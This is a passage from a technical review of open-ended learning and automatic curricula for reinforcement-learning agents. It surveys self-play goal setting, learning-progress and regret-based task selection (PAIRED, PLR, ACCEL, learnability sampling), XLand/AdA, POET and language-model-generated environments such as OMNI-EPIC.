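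Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) used the game to train a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Alice rearranged objects on a table and earned 5 points if Bob couldn't reproduce the arrangement. Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without training on the researchers' tests of those skills. Arms trained directly on the tests, with curricula the researchers designed and refined by hand, never learned to lift or stack. Alice also found goals outside the tests, such as a tower that it kept balanced with a joint of the arm.

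Bob learned all this partly by imitating Alice. Alice sets only goals it has just reached itself, so every goal comes with a worked solution, and whenever Bob failed, it trained on Alice's actions. Without this imitation, Bob failed every test.

The method needs an environment that an agent can reset or reverse, which rules out most of what a plant-disease laboratory does. Alice also can't set goals outside the goal space it was given. Plappert and colleagues decided that a goal was an arrangement of objects, wrote the check for success and penalised Alice for putting objects outside a set area, although they describe the method as free of human priors.

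### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that could in principle draw on every task a computer can describe. It starts with a problem solver, such as a neural network, and searches for a pair made up of a new task and a change to the solver. The pair must meet three conditions:

1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

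The system keeps the first pair of task and solution that passes and starts again. Searching for a task and a solution together can be much easier than searching for a solution alone, because the system can choose a task with a simple solution. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task.

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, made the search favour short proposals by giving a proposal of n bits at most 2^(m−n) units of computing time in round m. In round 10, a 4-bit proposal gets at most 64 units and a 9-bit one at most 2. Their solver was a small neural network that moved a viewing window over a photograph of Lugano, and a new skill meant reaching a particular pattern of internal activity and then halting. In one run it completed 340 tasks of its own, of which 67 were new skills and 273 were simplifications. Learning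 the new skills took less than eight hours on an ordinary PC. Each new skill required changes to fewer than three of the network's 1,120 connections on average, because the system can check a change faster when it affects few old skills.

PowerPlay therefore proposes tasks, keeps them within reach, checks them and remembers the solutions, which covers more of the six skills than any other system in this section. But its only measure of a task's worth is the computation needed to find and verify it, so it takes whichever new task needs the least. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it may collect easy tasks rather than hard ones, and that its own tasks could slow down learning on tasks people care about. Srivastava and colleagues hoped such play would instead prepare a system for outside tasks, as it seems to prepare babies, but they didn't test the system on any.

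### Goals in words

Most people would find a goal easier to understand when it is stated in a sentence. Language can also express goals that are awkward to write as coordinates, such as "sort objects by size", and familiar words can be combined into new goals. IMAGINE, a 2020 system from many of the researchers behind the autotelic survey, generated goals by recombining words. A simulated partner described what the agent had done in a virtual playroom, and the agent learned from these descriptions how to judge whether the goal in a sentence had been achieved. It then recombined words from the descriptions into goals the partner had never mentioned, though it could not go far beyond the vocabulary it had been given.

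LMA3 (2023) used a large language model to propose goals, describe what the agent had achieved and judge whether it had succeeded. This removes the need for handwritten goals and scoring functions, but if the model misjudges success, the agent practises the wrong thing.

A goal space made of sentences also contains many impossible goals. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) write in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that a successful agent has to ignore the random and unachievable parts of its world. An agent with thousands of goals can't find those parts by trying each goal repeatedly.

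### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained an agent to predict its progress instead. Their agent is a language model with 248 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A second copy of the same model reads a goal, and a small network turns the model's internal representation of it into an estimated chance of success, C(g). Training adjusts the estimates to fit the outcomes of recent attempts. Because similar goals come to have similar representations, an attempt at one goal also changes the estimates for others like it. The program keeps old versions of the estimator and calculates:

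progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

The agent picks some goals at random and samples the rest in proportion to this number. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

MAGELLAN was tested in Little-Zoo, a text game in which growing a lion takes several steps, starting with watering a plant. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and 80% of the goals are impossible because the scene lacks something essential. Another 16% only require grasping an object. Growing a carnivore makes up 0.1%, or about 25 goals in a training set of 25,000. Over 500,000 practice episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category. An agent whose designers had sorted the goals into groups learned faster, largely because all the impossible goals were in one group, which the agent could easily avoid.

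MAGELLAN also made predictions about goals it had never practised. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the method that used expert groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. Its error was much higher for carnivores, at 0.30. When the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training, MAGELLAN adapted better than the other method without expert groups if the agent was still learning something. If progress had stopped on every goal, MAGELLAN had no advantage because it had nothing to generalise from.

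This is good evidence that an agent can learn to judge which of many goals suit its current ability. However, the goals came from the designers' list of instructions and scenes, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the results to real-world settings.

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a successor from largely the same group, deals with goals that need many steps. A language model with 7 billion parameters plans by choosing subgoals, and a much smaller network carries them out. When the two reach a goal together, the small network trains on the whole sequence, so making a pickaxe can become a single step in a later plan. MAGELLAN chooses what to practise. After 250,000 steps in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, a HERAKLES agent that had practised collecting wood could collect four pieces in 91% of attempts, compared with 55% for the next-best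 method. But HERAKLES made a wooden pickaxe in 47% of attempts, compared with 75% for a language model without the smaller network. Here too, the agent was given all 17 of its goals, and Carta and colleagues leave generating goals to future work.

### Are language-model agents curious?

Developers of language-model agents often use the vocabulary of this research, describing their systems as curious or exploratory. Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, argue that these agents are only sampling. The weights of a language model normally stay fixed while it works. Adding randomness, generating many answers or retrieving documents changes what the model reads or which outputs it produces, but the function from text to output remains the same. They would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet the first four of these commitments, and "open-ended curious" for agents that meet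 all five:

1. Predict the environment. The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, as opposed to predicting its own text.
2. Update from interaction. The predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes.
3. Act to learn. The agent chooses actions partly because they should improve its predictions.
4. Retain the improvement. What it learned remains available after the observations have dropped out of the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once.
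5. Choose what to investigate. The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting.

In one example, an agent investigates a new material. A sampling agent generates a variety of hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, then runs the experiment it expects to learn the most from.

The table gives their verdicts on some well-known systems.

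| Systems | How they work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CDE, CoVo | Reward a model for text that it finds improbable | Wrong target: the signal concerns the model's own output |
| Reflexion, Voyager | Store notes on failures, or reusable code | Memory, but no predictions to guide the choice of action |
| The AI Scientist, AlphaEvolve, FunSearch, CORAL | Search for ideas or programs within a problem people have set | Impressive work, but short of commitment 5 |
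| WorldLLM, SENSEI, AutoDiscovery | Choose actions according to what they expect to learn | Close to the target on 1 to 4, but not on 5 |

AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth commitment. It chooses its own questions without a stated research goal, but only about datasets that people have supplied. WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its environment, slightly complicates the history of curiosity research. It did best when it sought out prediction errors, and a version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

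Amayuelas and colleagues answer three objections, including that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that interaction isn't enough, and cite a study by Engländer and others in which agents discovered useful information and then failed to act on it. They also answer the objection that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, replying that it usually does so in training, before the agent meets the situation it has to investigate.

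The hardest objection concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at something from the text in front of it. A coding agent that has seen three failed builds can often predict the fourth better than the first. Some researchers describe this as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model narrows down what kind of situation it is in. On this view, the agent updates a model of the world as its context grows. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy commitments 1 and 2. They argue that it doesn't satisfy commitment 3, because the agent doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions, or commitment 4, because the improvement is lost when the text that produced it is lost.

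The argument about commitment 4 is weak for an agent with a harness, because such an agent can write its conclusions to a file and read them the next day. The proposed test allows this, since it requires predictions to stay accurate after a reset that clears the context but keeps stored records.

Fixed weights don't settle whether an agent meets commitment 3. A fixed function can still take in a history of experiments and return the most informative next one, just as a chess program with unchanging code can respond to a new position. By the paper's own account, WorldLLM meets the first four commitments without any change to its language model's weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a frontier agent acts to learn. The paper partly concedes this, since for systems whose workings are hidden inside a network it concludes only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated",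 which is a more defensible claim than the one in its title.

One proposed experiment has two parts. Researchers would first offer an agent several actions of similar value for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. They would then remove the agent's internal reward for learning and see whether the preference disappears. The first part would work on any agent. The second works only if the agent has a separate reward for learning that researchers can remove, and a language model that learned to favor informative experiments during training may not have one.

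## Choosing practice tasks of the right difficulty

An agent that can propose goals still has to choose which ones to practise now. Automatic curricula choose or create training tasks to suit the learner's current ability. Some use learning progress, which is based on recent changes in the agent's success rate, but many others rely mainly on its current performance. Most of these choose whole environments, such as mazes or obstacle courses, rather than goals within one environment.

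### The learnability score

Like the walker facing a wall it can never clear, or flat ground it has mastered, an agent learns almost nothing from a batch of attempts that all end the same way. Suppose an attempt scores X = 1 for a pass and X = 0 for a fail, and the agent passes with probability p. The average score is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of X² is also p, and the variance is:

Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

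This is the learnability score. It is unrelated to the learnability condition in the definition of open-endedness, which concerns an observer's predictions.

| Success rate p | Learnability score | Chance that ten attempts all end the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 82% |

A task's score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing it, so a task the agent nearly always fails scores as low as one it nearly always passes. Both score about 13 times lower than a task it passes half the time. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) also interpret the score as a rough measure of expected improvement, because p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the agent's room to improve. They cite a proof by Tzannetos and others that, in two simple learning settings, always picking the highest-scoring task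 gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

The score measures only immediate learning potential, so a task with p = 0 scores zero even if the agent is one small insight away from solving it. The score also fails on games of chance. The coin drop, for example, stays at 0.25 however long the agent trains. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit the score to pass-or-fail tasks that don't involve chance.

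### Regret

A different measure compares the agent with the best possible performance. Call one fixed version of an environment a level, such as a maze with its walls in particular places. The agent's regret on a level is:

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 otherwise. In one maze, a winding corridor leads to the goal, and the agent gets there in 20% of its attempts. A perfect policy would always get there, so the regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In another maze, walls seal off the goal. Even a perfect policy would earn 0 there, as the agent does, so the regret is 0. A curriculum that selects mazes by lowest score would choose the sealed maze, whereas one that selects by highest regret would choose the maze with the winding corridor.

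Regret and the learnability score differ most for a solvable maze that the agent has never solved, where regret is 1, the maximum, and learnability is 0. The agent may learn nothing from training on such mazes. Rutherford and colleagues cite work by Beukman and others in which a mismatch of this kind caused learning to stagnate even with exact regret. A more common problem is that the exact regret is unknown, because calculating it requires the best policy for every level.

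### PAIRED

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a stand-in for the best policy. In unsupervised environment design, researchers provide an environment with free parameters, such as wall positions, and an algorithm sets them. Random settings rarely produce anything like a maze, and a program trained to make the agent fail soon learns to seal off the goal.

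Decision theorists had met the same choice in asking how to act when the probabilities are unknown. One can treat all possibilities as equally likely, as Laplace suggested, or prepare for the worst, as Abraham Wald did. Leonard Savage instead proposed minimising the largest regret one might suffer. PAIRED, the algorithm Dennis and colleagues introduced, approximates Savage's rule with three neural networks: a level designer, a learner and a rival. Each round of training has four steps:

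1. The level designer places the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The learner and the rival each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the rival's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the level designer and the rival to increase this number, and the learner to reduce it.

The level designer earns 0 if the level is impossible, because both players earn 0, or if both players have mastered it, because the difference between their rewards is 0. It is rewarded only for levels that the rival can solve and the learner can't solve reliably. When faster solutions earn more, the easiest of these levels bring it the highest reward. Suppose the learner fails two mazes, and the rival earns 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one. The short maze has the higher estimated regret, so the level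 designer has an incentive to start there and move on when the learner catches up. Alice had a similar incentive in the game with Bob, but could only set tasks within an existing environment.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had drawn, with 50 trials per maze. Learners trained with PAIRED solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%, which is only nine successes. Learners trained against a level designer that minimised their scores solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the harder maze. Those trained on random levels solved neither.

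The regret estimate depends on the rival's skill. If neither the agent nor the rival can solve a level, its estimated regret is zero, even if the level is solvable. The level designer is also hard to train because it places dozens of blocks before it receives any reward.

### What minimax regret guarantees

PAIRED also comes with a theorem. Under two conditions, the learner ends up with a minimax-regret policy, meaning one whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible:

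π* = argmin over π of [ max over levels θ of regret(π, θ) ]

The first condition is that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which none of the three networks could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The second is that the level designer and the rival could not produce a larger regret even by changing their behaviour together. Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the learner does at least as well as the rival on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the rival performs poorly.

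A further theorem shows conditions under which a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. It assumes that some single policy can do this, and that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, with returns varying less within each class than the gap between the two.

These conditions are hard to meet. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several networks against one another may never converge. A single policy that always succeeds may also not exist. For example, two levels may look identical from the start, but one has the goal behind the left door and the other has it behind the right, with a fatal drop behind the wrong door. No policy can always succeed on both, and the best an agent can do is pick a door at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 on each level. The guarantee is therefore sometimes much weaker than the usual summary, which is that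 the agent will be able to solve every solvable level.

### Keeping and editing good levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) does without a trained level designer. A random generator produces levels, and the algorithm, known as PLR, keeps the promising ones in a buffer. Before each episode it decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one. A new level enters the buffer if it scores high enough to displace another. PLR chooses levels for replay with this probability:

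P = (1 − ρ)·P_S + ρ·P_C

P_S gives more probability to levels with high scores, and P_C gives more to levels the agent hasn't played for a long time. Suppose the buffer holds only two levels. Level A has a score weight of 3 and was last played 10 episodes ago, while level B has a weight of 1 and was last played 90 episodes ago. P_S is then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and P_C is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With ρ = 0.2, PLR replays A with probability 0.62 and B with probability 0.38. P_C is necessary because a level's score is based on the agent as it was when it last played that level.

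The scores come from the agent's value function V, a network that predicts the return the agent will obtain from its current position. After each step, the algorithm can calculate how far the prediction was off:

δ = r + γV(next position) − V(current position)

Some versions of PLR use the size of this error as the score. Two other common scores estimate regret. Positive value loss averages only the errors where the agent did better than predicted. MaxMC takes the agent's highest return on the level and subtracts the average of its current predictions, so a best return of 1 and an average prediction of 0.3 give a score of 0.7.

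The original PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) provided one with a small change to the algorithm. The agent plays new levels only so that the algorithm can score them, and it learns only from replayed levels. It therefore learns from less data but tends to perform better. However, this guarantee depends on regret, which the algorithm can only estimate. PLR generally outperformed PAIRED until *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) brought PAIRED to a comparable level, partly by rewarding the level designer and both players for more varied behaviour.

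As an agent improves, a random generator becomes less and less likely to produce anything that still challenges it. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore edit levels that have already proved useful. Their algorithm, ACCEL, starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and repeats this cycle:

1. Train the agent on a high-regret level from the buffer.
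2. Make a few random changes to that level, such as adding a wall or moving the goal.
3. Run the agent on the edited level without training it.
4. Keep the edited level if its estimated regret is high enough.

Editing good levels to make new ones works if similar levels have similar regret, so that a small change to a good level usually gives another good one. Similar levels can still require very different behaviour. In three edited versions of one maze, the agent's first view was nearly the same, but it had to set off in different directions.

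On the two-legged walker's obstacle courses, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as PLR. In mazes far larger than any in training, it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for PLR. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule they had not been taught, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. ACCEL also produced courses about as hard as those of POET, an earlier evolutionary system, using less than half a percent as many simulated steps. But on new courses that combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground, ACCEL's walkers succeeded only 12% of the time.

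### Do the estimates measure regret?

Rutherford and colleagues checked whether the usual scores identify useful levels in JaxNav, where a simulated robot uses a laser rangefinder to steer around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and calculated positive value loss, MaxMC and the learnability score for each.

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues summarise this as the estimates correlating with success rate instead of regret, but the correlations were weak enough that it may be fairer to call the scores mostly noise. The likely cause is the value function, which makes poor predictions when the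 robot can see only a small part of its surroundings.

Their replacement, sampling for learnability, is simpler. In its standard form, the algorithm generates 5,000 random levels, runs the agent on them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). It then trains the agent for 50 updates, with half the levels drawn from this set and half generated at random, and builds a new set.

To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels and retested each agent on the ones where it did worst. Agents trained with learnability sampling did better on their worst levels over a wide range of cut-offs. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success, so learnability sampling made agents more robust there rather than more skilled in general. With four robots in the same space, learnability sampling beat training on random levels, but PLR and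 ACCEL did not.

On solvable JaxNav levels, regret is close to 1 − p, the agent's failure rate. When the curriculum used only these levels, sampling by this nearly exact regret did as well as sampling by learnability. This suggests that the theory behind regret is sound and that poor estimates of regret cause the weaker results. When the curriculum also included impossible levels, 1 − p performed badly because it was highest on those levels. Learnability doesn't require filtering them out, since it is zero on any level the agent never solves.

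Learnability sampling needs thousands of trial runs that don't train the agent, which is practical only in a fast simulator. Predicting success rates, as MAGELLAN does, is one way to avoid many of these runs. Learnability sampling also needs a generator that produces enough valid levels at random. PLR is still in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) builds on it with prediction errors as scores, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses its mixture of score and staleness to choose levels.

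### Watching the agent play

A single number can miss an agent that is about to succeed. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from the strategy game StarCraft. A team of agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to the last enemy. The team's win rate p was 0%, so p(1 − p) would also be 0. The paper's system kept training the team on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

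The system, called VIP, trains the agents on one task for 10 million steps and records a video of them playing. A 7-billion-parameter model that can process video and text receives the video, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next one. A small program matches the recommendation to the closest valid task. Each curriculum had 16 tasks, drawn from 12 maps at various difficulties. Pantè and colleagues then trained the agents for another 10 million steps on each of three new maps and measured their win rates, averaged over five runs.

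| Curriculum | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| VIP without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| None, trained only on the new map | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the second map, only VIP produced a team that could win reliably, and removing the video eliminated the benefit. VIP's lead over random tasks on the third map is uncertain because VIP's margins of error are around 20 percentage points, and on the first map it has essentially no lead. PLR did worse than no curriculum at all, perhaps because it kept choosing from a narrow range of tasks. That makes it a weak baseline, and Pantè and colleagues didn't test learnability sampling. Training directly on each new map beat VIP on two of the three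 maps, but it used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for each map, and that tuning took about 100 times as many steps per map as VIP's whole curriculum.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind ran the largest tests of automatic curricula. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a family of three-dimensional simulated worlds. A task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals are logical combinations of simple relations. In hide and seek, for example, one player must see the opponent, who must avoid being seen.

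Difficulty is harder to judge when a task includes other players, because an opponent may be hard to beat in one level and easy to beat in another. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately can therefore miss the hardest pair. MAESTRO, a method for two-player games in Samvelyan's thesis, addresses this by keeping a separate buffer of high-regret levels for each opponent.

Stooke and colleagues generated tasks based on the agents' performance, and found this particularly important compared with sampling tasks evenly. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve. It could also play versions of capture the flag, a game it had not seen in training.

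AdA, the successor, had to learn new rules during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added hidden rules to XLand, such as one that turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. A player gets several trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. AdA keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. Its weights stay fixed during a test, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from what it remembers.

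The extended XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The researchers sampled 25 billion of them in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most were too hard or too easy to be useful at any given time, so the researchers tried two ways of choosing among them:

- A filter ran AdA ten times on each candidate task. It accepted the task if AdA did well in at most half of the runs, the scores varied, and the results differed from those of an agent that did nothing.
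- A version of PLR kept a buffer of 1,000 tasks, scored by the errors in AdA's value predictions on the last trial. Errors on earlier trials are a poor guide because AdA is still experimenting then.

Both methods did much better than sampling tasks evenly. PLR did better than the filter, especially when AdA had many trials in which to adapt. The average difficulty of the selected tasks rose during training, although neither method aimed for this directly. Each result comes from a single training run, but Bauer and colleagues report little variation between runs. PLR's success here does not necessarily contradict the findings of Rutherford and colleagues, because even a crude score like prediction error can be far better than none when most of the pool is useless. In a simplified grid version of XLand, Rutherford and colleagues found that learnability sampling did better still.

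To compare AdA with people, researchers had 100 players complete 23 practice tasks and then attempt 30 hand-written tasks. Both AdA and the players improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply. The players experienced lag that may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is of how quickly they adapted, not of overall skill. AdA solved some tasks requiring precise control that the players couldn't, but it failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

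The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps over about five weeks, including the time spent training a smaller network that taught it at the start. It was still improving at the end, but in tests of different network sizes, the gains had slowed for every size. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the larger network benefited more from the extra tasks. Hughes and colleagues expect that, with ten times the computing power, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended.

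The space of 10⁴⁰ tasks comes from combining a small number of parts: four shapes, three colours, seven relations, and up to five hidden rules in a scene of at most 20 objects. A curriculum can find the tasks in this space that suit an agent's current ability, and there is strong evidence that this speeds up learning. But it can't supply kinds of task that the space doesn't contain, and it helps little when useful tasks are as rare as tool use was for AdA. These methods provide the second of the six skills, choosing tasks of the right difficulty, most reliably when simulation takes little compute and success is easy to check. In all of these methods, people decided what a level could contain and what counted as solving it.

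## Inventing new environments to learn in

XLand is a large but fixed space of environments, and choosing settings within such a space does not enlarge it. Suppose two numbers describe an obstacle course, the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. Changing the gap width from 3 to 4 may give a course that no walker has met before, but no choice of the two numbers will produce a see-saw. For that, the generator needs a new parameter or a different way of describing courses. Researchers have tried describing environments with a handful of numbers, a small neural network, program code and generated video.

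### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, wanted one program to invent problems and solve them in the same run. They used the two-legged walker, on courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. POET keeps up to 20 courses at a time and pairs each with its own neural network, which trains on that course. It starts with flat ground and a random network. From then on it trains constantly and carries out the other steps at intervals:

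1. Create courses. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, which usually means it can reach the end, that course may have offspring. POET copies eligible courses with small random changes, such as stumps 0.2 units taller, until it has 512 candidates.
2. Filter them. The walker assigned to a candidate must score between 50 and 300 on it. This is the minimal criterion, and it removes courses that are hopeless or trivial for the current walkers. POET gives priority to candidates that differ most from earlier courses, and retires the oldest courses when it runs out of room.
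3. Train. Each walker practises on its own course.
4. Transfer. POET tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The walker loses 100 points if it falls, and POET counts a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

The lower limit of 50 lets POET accept courses that no walker can finish yet, provided that one can make some progress. A predecessor from 2017, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a new maze only if one of its current maze-solvers could already solve it.

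The training method is an evolution strategy. It makes 512 copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and runs them all on the course. It then changes the original weights θ like this:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Eᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Eᵢ is that copy's score, n is 512, σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the size of the step. Noise that led to high scores counts for more, so the weights move in its direction.

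Transfers between courses can correct a walker's bad habits. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of this upright walker returned to the flat course and replaced the shuffler. After 3,000 iterations, the upright walker scored 349, compared with 309 for the shuffler when Wang and colleagues left it to train alone. POET tested walkers from other courses as replacements nearly 19,000 times, and replaced the existing walker in about half of those tests. In three runs without transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

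### Could direct training have done the same?

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers from scratch five times on each with the same evolution strategy. The best score on any course was 39.6, far below the 230 that counts as solving it. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a difficult obstacle, since there is a 100-point penalty for falling but none for standing still.

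A curriculum aimed at the target course was a stronger baseline. It started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder in small random steps towards the target, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. It had as many training steps as POET had spent on the course and all its ancestors. Wang and colleagues graded courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of 2.4 units or more, gaps of 6 or more, and roughness of 4.5 or more. The curriculum often solved courses that met one condition, but failed on those that met two or three.

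This is good evidence that the obvious route to a hard course can fail. It is weaker evidence that POET is the better method overall, because all the targets were courses that POET had already solved. A test on courses chosen by someone else might have included some that only the curriculum could solve, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. ACCEL later matched the difficulty of POET's courses with a single agent and far less simulation, so transfers between many walkers, though essential within POET, are evidently not the only way to build hard courses out of easier ones.

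### Enhanced POET

POET measured how new a course was by comparing its obstacle settings with those of earlier courses. This works only if every course has the same list of settings. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) replaced this comparison with a measure based on how the walkers perform, which counts a course as new if it changes which walkers do well.

The table gives an example with invented scores. The program ranks the walkers on each course and rescales the ranks to run from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst.

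| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C | Rescaled ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle hills | 260 | 200 | 120 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Steeper hills | 210 | 150 | 70 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 70 | 130 | 220 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. It is 0 for the two hilly courses and √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 between either of them and the stumps. Walker C might keep a leg raised, which wastes energy on smooth ground but helps it step over stumps. The novelty of a course is its average distance to the five nearest courses, past or present. Before ranking, the program clips very high and very low scores so that differences between walkers that all fail badly don't count.

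This measure doesn't rely on features specific to the course, such as stumps or gaps, so in principle it also works for mazes or driving. It does require varied agents, because an obstacle that slows every walker equally leaves the ranking unchanged and so doesn't count as new. On the original type of course, it also needed 82% more training steps to match the variety and difficulty that the hand-designed measure achieved. A stricter test for transfers saved about a fifth of the training steps.

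A general measure of novelty let the researchers change how they described the terrain. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The terrain usually begins flat or sloping and becomes more intricate as random changes add neurons and connections to the network.

They also proposed checking whether the system was still making progress by counting the new environments it had created and solved. An environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far in the run, including retired ones, and the system later solves it. With the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. With Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses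 taking longer to learn. Both the algorithm and the terrain differed between the two systems, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects, though the original's short list of obstacles is a likely reason its count levelled off early.

The new terrain was again too hard for direct methods. The researchers selected 15 courses from five runs, which Enhanced POET had solved at early, middle and late stages. They tried the evolution strategy and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on these courses. They used each method both directly and with a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to full height in steps of 2%. These methods solved some of the early courses but did much worse on later ones.

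A rising count is better evidence than a collection of strange landscapes, because every course counted must have once been hard and later been solved. But another difficult slope adds as much to the count as a new kind of problem. Wang and colleagues expect the count to stop rising eventually, when there are no new courses left that the walker could physically cross.

### Environments written as code

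A language model can describe an environment by writing a program for it. In Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), *OMNI-EPIC*, the program also contains the reward, so the system can invent what the agent has to do as well as where it does it. OMNI-EPIC starts from three task descriptions and works like this:

1. A language model reads some related tasks from an archive, including ones the robot failed, and proposes a new task in English.
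2. A language model turns the proposal into Python code for PyBullet, an existing physics simulator. The code places the objects, updates the world at each step, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt is over. If it doesn't run, the model receives the error message and revises the code, up to five times.
3. A filter discards tasks that a language model finds uninteresting.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot on the task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier one.
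5. A success function, which the model wrote with the environment, checks the result. Solved tasks go into the archive. A failed task returns to step 2 for changes, such as a simpler world or a different reward, and enters the archive as a failure if the robot still can't learn it.

The success function is separate from the reward because they serve different purposes. If the task is to run forward, a useful reward might increase with the robot's speed and when its legs move in a regular cycle. The success function only has to check whether the robot has passed a certain point. Since the robot doesn't train on the success function, it is less likely to learn a trick that satisfies it.

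In one of five short runs, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected one. The archive affected later proposals in sensible ways. After the robot had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross it. When the robot couldn't push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. A longer run of 200 iterations began with tasks that had no moving objects and progressed to tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. Faldor and colleagues skipped training in that run and assumed every task was solvable, so the run shows how varied the proposals were but not what a robot could learn from them.

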